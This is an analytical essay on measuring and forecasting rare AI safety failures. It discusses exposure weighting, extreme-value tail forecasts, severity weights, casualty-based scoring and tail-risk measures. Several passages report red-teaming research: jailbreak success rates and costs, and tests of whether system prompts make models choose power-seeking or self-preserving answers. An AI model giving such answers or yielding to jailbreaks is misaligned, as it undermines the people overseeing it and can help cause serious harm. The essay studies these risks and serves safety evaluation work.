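The paper argues that ordinary testing hides the gap between the models, because their scores were nearly equal (0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS) when each answered every prompt three times. But collecting more answers doesn't systematically raise or lower an average. Under the paper's scoring rule, which gives half credit for a harmless response without an explicit refusal, the labels from 100 answers per prompt imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's two scores differ by about six standard errors, so something other than the number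 of answers probably differed between the two tests.

Multiplying by 100,000 assumes that the traffic resembles the 90 prompts, meaning that users send only requests from risk categories such as fraud, weapons and privacy violations, in equal numbers. If only 1% of a product's queries come from these categories, in the same proportions, and the model never fails on the rest, the broadest definition gives 195 incidents per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 78 for GPT-OSS.

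Adding harmless traffic doesn't change the ratio, but changing the mix of risky requests might. Suppose one model fails 10% of requests about fraud and 1% of requests about weapons, while another fails 1% of the fraud requests and 4% of the weapons requests. With equal numbers of each request, the first model has 2.2 times as many failures as the second. If 90% of the requests are about weapons, it has about half as many as the second. Broadwater's results varied strongly by category, and no model had a low failure rate in every category.

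The test's decoding settings also have to match the product's. GPT-OSS's failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while Gemma's hardly changed. In a product that samples at 0.8, the ratio of Gemma's failure rate to GPT-OSS's would be about 6 instead of 2.5.

Even for traffic of the right kind, 9,000 responses to 90 prompts may provide little more information than 90 independent results, because repeated responses to the same prompt at temperature zero usually get the same verdict. Gemma's rate of 19.5% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 28% for the wider population of such prompts.

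Broadwater calls the calculation a first-order approximation and ties the results to the "operational profile" that the test covers. In reliability engineering, an operational profile describes the conditions in which a system is used and how often each occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), whom Broadwater cites, model reliability under a stated profile. Even without such a model, an evaluator could publish the failure rate for each of the 18 categories so that developers can apply their own N_k.

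### Forecasting failures on untested queries

Exposure weights can't account for queries too rare to appear in the suite. A product that handles billions of queries will receive some that are far more likely to cause a failure than anything in a sample of 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely those queries are to cause a failure by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in the sample.

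Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and estimate each query's failure probability p. In most of their experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one particular harmful answer from its token probabilities, which requires no repeated sampling.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). This keeps the queries in the same order.
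3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the share of queries that score at least as high. For the top query this is 1 in 1,000, for the next 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in any other number, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

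A straight line implies that the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−8, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent is multiplied by 0.75, from −8 to −6, so the line predicts that 1 query in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 10^−4.5.

| One query in | Has a failure probability of at least |
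|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the tail: the highest failure probability among n queries, the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

An expected count is not among them, but it can be calculated from the same line. In the example, the average failure probability over all queries is about 3 in 100 million, so a billion queries would produce about 30 failures. Roughly 96% of those failures would come from the 1 in 1,000 queries most likely to cause one. A sample of 1,000 contains about one such query, so the average failure probability in the sample would usually be far too low, even if the evaluator measured every probability exactly.

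### How accurate the forecasts were

In the misuse experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

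| Forecast | Line through top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a more favourable result: 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000. Over all the settings in the paper, 72% of forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten. If these are the same forecasts that had an average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared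 with 72% for the baseline, so they tended to err on the cautious side.

The misuse tests mainly used the probability of one exact answer or keyword. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key information. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average and were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 0.5.

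Jones and colleagues also tested whether unusual system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline, and Anthropic reports these figures in its summary. But a developer mainly needs a forecast when no tested system prompt has yet made the bad answer more likely than not. In those cases the average error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline, which is a much smaller advantage.

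### The same source of queries

In all these tests, the small sample and the large set came from the same source, so they measure how well the method extrapolates to more queries but not how well it works on queries from a different source. Jones and colleagues state that they assume the source stays the same, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

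A rare kind of query can make the forecast far too low even if the source never changes. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 uses a jailbreak that works 40% of the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Over a billion queries, this jailbreak would cause 4,000 failures, compared with the 30 that the line predicts.

The fit also depends heavily on a few queries. In the earlier example, suppose the 1-in-1,000 probability had been 0.00001 instead of 0.000001. A line through the two points would then predict 0.06 instead of 0.003 for the most dangerous query in a million. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The paper suggests adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

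Jones and colleagues proposed importance sampling as a way to estimate the failure probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues have since developed it. OpenAI's replayed conversations make the sample resemble real traffic, but on their own they can't measure the rarest failures. An evaluator could combine the two methods by sampling real conversations, estimating a failure probability for each, and extrapolating only to conversations rarer than any in the sample. The forecast would still assume that users will behave next month as they did last month.

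### How many minor failures equal a severe one

Incidents differ in how much harm they do. A severity weight s_k states how much one failure of kind k counts, and a weighted score is

risk score = Σ s_k N_k p_k

For a single run of a suite, every N_k is the number of items of that kind.

Suppose a new model, Model A, has 4 expected minor failures and 0.02 expected severe failures per run of a suite, while another, Model B, has 1 and 0.05. If a minor failure counts 1 and a severe failure counts w, Model A's score is 4 + 0.02w and Model B's is 1 + 0.05w. The scores are equal when w = 3/0.03 = 100.

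| Weight of a severe failure | Model A | Model B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.5 | B |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 24 | 51 | A |

The weight w is a judgement about harm, so test results cannot determine whether it should be 10 or 1,000. If the evaluator reports the break-even weight of 100, readers only have to decide whether a severe failure is more or less than 100 times as bad as a minor one. This is easier than choosing an exact weight, and it prevents a developer from hiding a convenient weight in the score.

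The break-even weight can be uncertain because it depends on the rarest failures. In 100 runs, Model A would have about 2 severe failures and Model B about 5. Even if the models were equally prone to severe failures, B would have at least 5 of the 7 severe failures about 23% of the time. An evaluator would need around 600 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With much less data, the evaluator may be confident that B has fewer minor failures but not that there is any weight at which A is safer.

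Severity weights also magnify errors that barely affect a plain count. In the beta-binomial example, shrinkage left the total nearly unchanged, but if each failure on the 120 safest items had a severity weight of 100, shrinkage would add about 98 to the score.

### Published risk scores

Published scores cover different parts of the path from a request to actual harm. A full score for misuse would multiply at least four quantities for each kind of request: how often it occurs, the chance that the model complies, the chance that someone then carries out the harmful act, and the severity of the result.

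Chen and colleagues focus on the last two. They define expected harm as the severity multiplied by the probability that a user succeeds in acting on the response. A language model rates both the severity and the difficulty of acting on the response from 1 to 5. The difficulty rating takes account of the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved, and the probability falls as the difficulty rises. This corrects a weakness of attack success rates, which count a plan that nobody could carry out the same as one that anyone could.

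The results depend on how the ratings are converted to numbers, and the definition allows more than one rule. For example, one response might have severity 5 and difficulty 5, and another severity 2 and difficulty 1. If the probability of acting is one divided by the difficulty, the second response has twice the expected harm of the first. If the probability falls tenfold with each step of difficulty, the second has 4,000 times the expected harm.

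If a severity rating of 1 to 5 is used directly as a weight, the worst harm also counts at most five times as much as the mildest. With weights of 1 and 5, Model A scores 4.1 and Model B 1.25, so B looks more than three times as safe even if its severe failures could kill thousands of people. The weights should reflect how much worse one harm is than another, but the ratings only rank harms.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat* scoring uses casualties as its unit and so avoids this problem. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, score a model's instructions for making a weapon as follows:

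expected casualties per year = attempts per year × chance that every step succeeds × casualties per successful attack

A program estimates the probability that each step succeeds by comparing the step with questions from existing benchmarks. The product of these probabilities is the chance that every step succeeds, which was 0.82% for one chemical agent. Past attacks averaged 2,315 casualties, so the expected number per attempt is about 19. Kim and Potluri assumed 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which gave 568 expected casualties a year.

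The number of attempts is the weakest part of this calculation, because it counts every mass murderer as someone who tries to build this weapon. The paper lists five major attacks with the agent since 1975, or about one every ten years. At that rate, the same formula gives roughly 2 casualties a year. The success probabilities are also uncertain. For a biological agent, the program estimated a 1.2% chance of success, while two annotators with PhDs estimated 16.5%.

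Multiplying probabilities, unlike adding them, requires that the steps be independent or that each probability be conditional on the success of the earlier steps. If ten steps each succeed 62% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.8% of attempts when the steps are independent, but in 62% when one underlying skill determines them all. Kim and Potluri calculate that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the result by only about 1%, but their derivation assumes that the deviations cancel out on average. Errors in the same direction compound, so if all ten probabilities are 10% too high, the result is 2.6 times too high. Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even that precision seems optimistic with these inputs.

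Some scores ignore unreliable failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, treats a jailbreak's success rate as zero if it is 50% or less and as fully reliable if it is above 90%. The report uses these discounted rates to estimate how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field. The discount makes sense for an attacker who wants a dependable tool, but not for a forecast of incidents, because a failure probability of 0.40 still produces 40 failures in 100 uses on average. The same discount would reduce the invented suite's expected count from 9.32 to 0.

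### When one failure is too many

A weighted total lets a low rate of minor failures offset a higher rate of severe ones. Critics object that this is the wrong measure where a single failure is intolerable. They argue that no reduction in rude answers should compensate for a failure that could cause thousands of deaths, and that an average over many runs means little to the people affected by the one run that goes wrong.

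Raising the severity weight addresses only part of this objection. With a large enough weight, the minor failures no longer affect the ranking, but the score is still an average, so a 1% chance of 100 simultaneous disasters gets the same score as one certain disaster.

A better reply is to report the chance of any severe failure beside the expected count. The chance never exceeds the expected count, and the two are often close when severe failures are rare. In one run, the chance of a severe failure is at most 2% for Model A and at most 5% for Model B. An evaluator who will accept no more than 3% can approve A but not B without further evidence, regardless of their minor failures. The limit has to be above zero, because a limit of zero would exclude every model with any chance of a severe failure.

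The chance of at least one failure becomes less useful as exposure grows, because it approaches 100%. If severe failures are independent, the chance is 95% with 3 expected a year and practically 100% with 30. The expected count still shows the tenfold difference, so both numbers are worth reporting.

An evaluator can also report conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst 5% of cases (or some other small share). For runs of the invented suite, this average is about 15 failures if the items fail independently. It is about 21 if the 20 worst items share an attack that works in only half the runs, as in the earlier example, although the expected count is still 9.32.

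*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied this measure to 11 models and 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models rated the harm in each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The paper combined these ratings into one score per prompt and reported each model's mean score and its average over the worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean | Average over worst 5% |
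|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

In the results published by Abhishek and colleagues, the mean and the tail rank all 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a slightly worse tail. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the tails differ by at most 13%. These results give little support for the paper's argument that averages hide differences in the tail, or for its claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold there.

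The tail measure could still matter on a suite with a few very dangerous items, and reporting it takes no extra work once the per-prompt scores exist. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding models whose tail measure exceeds a chosen limit, rather than ranking all models by an average. They caution that their scores are not calibrated probabilities of real harm. Two of the three graders were also among the models tested, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best result.

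Their worst 5% consists of prompts, whereas the figures of 15 and 21 failures in the invented suite refer to runs. The worst prompts show where a model is weak, but someone planning for emergencies needs to know how many failures might occur together in the worst runs. That number depends on how failures are related as well as on the item probabilities.

Both replies to the objection depend on estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a developer wants to show that a million uses will cause at most 0.01 severe failures in expectation. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million independent draws from the same kind of traffic with no severe failures. Few evaluators can run such a test, so a claim this strong has to rest on importance sampling, an extrapolated tail, or evidence from outside the suite, such as safeguards that would stop the harm even if the model failed.
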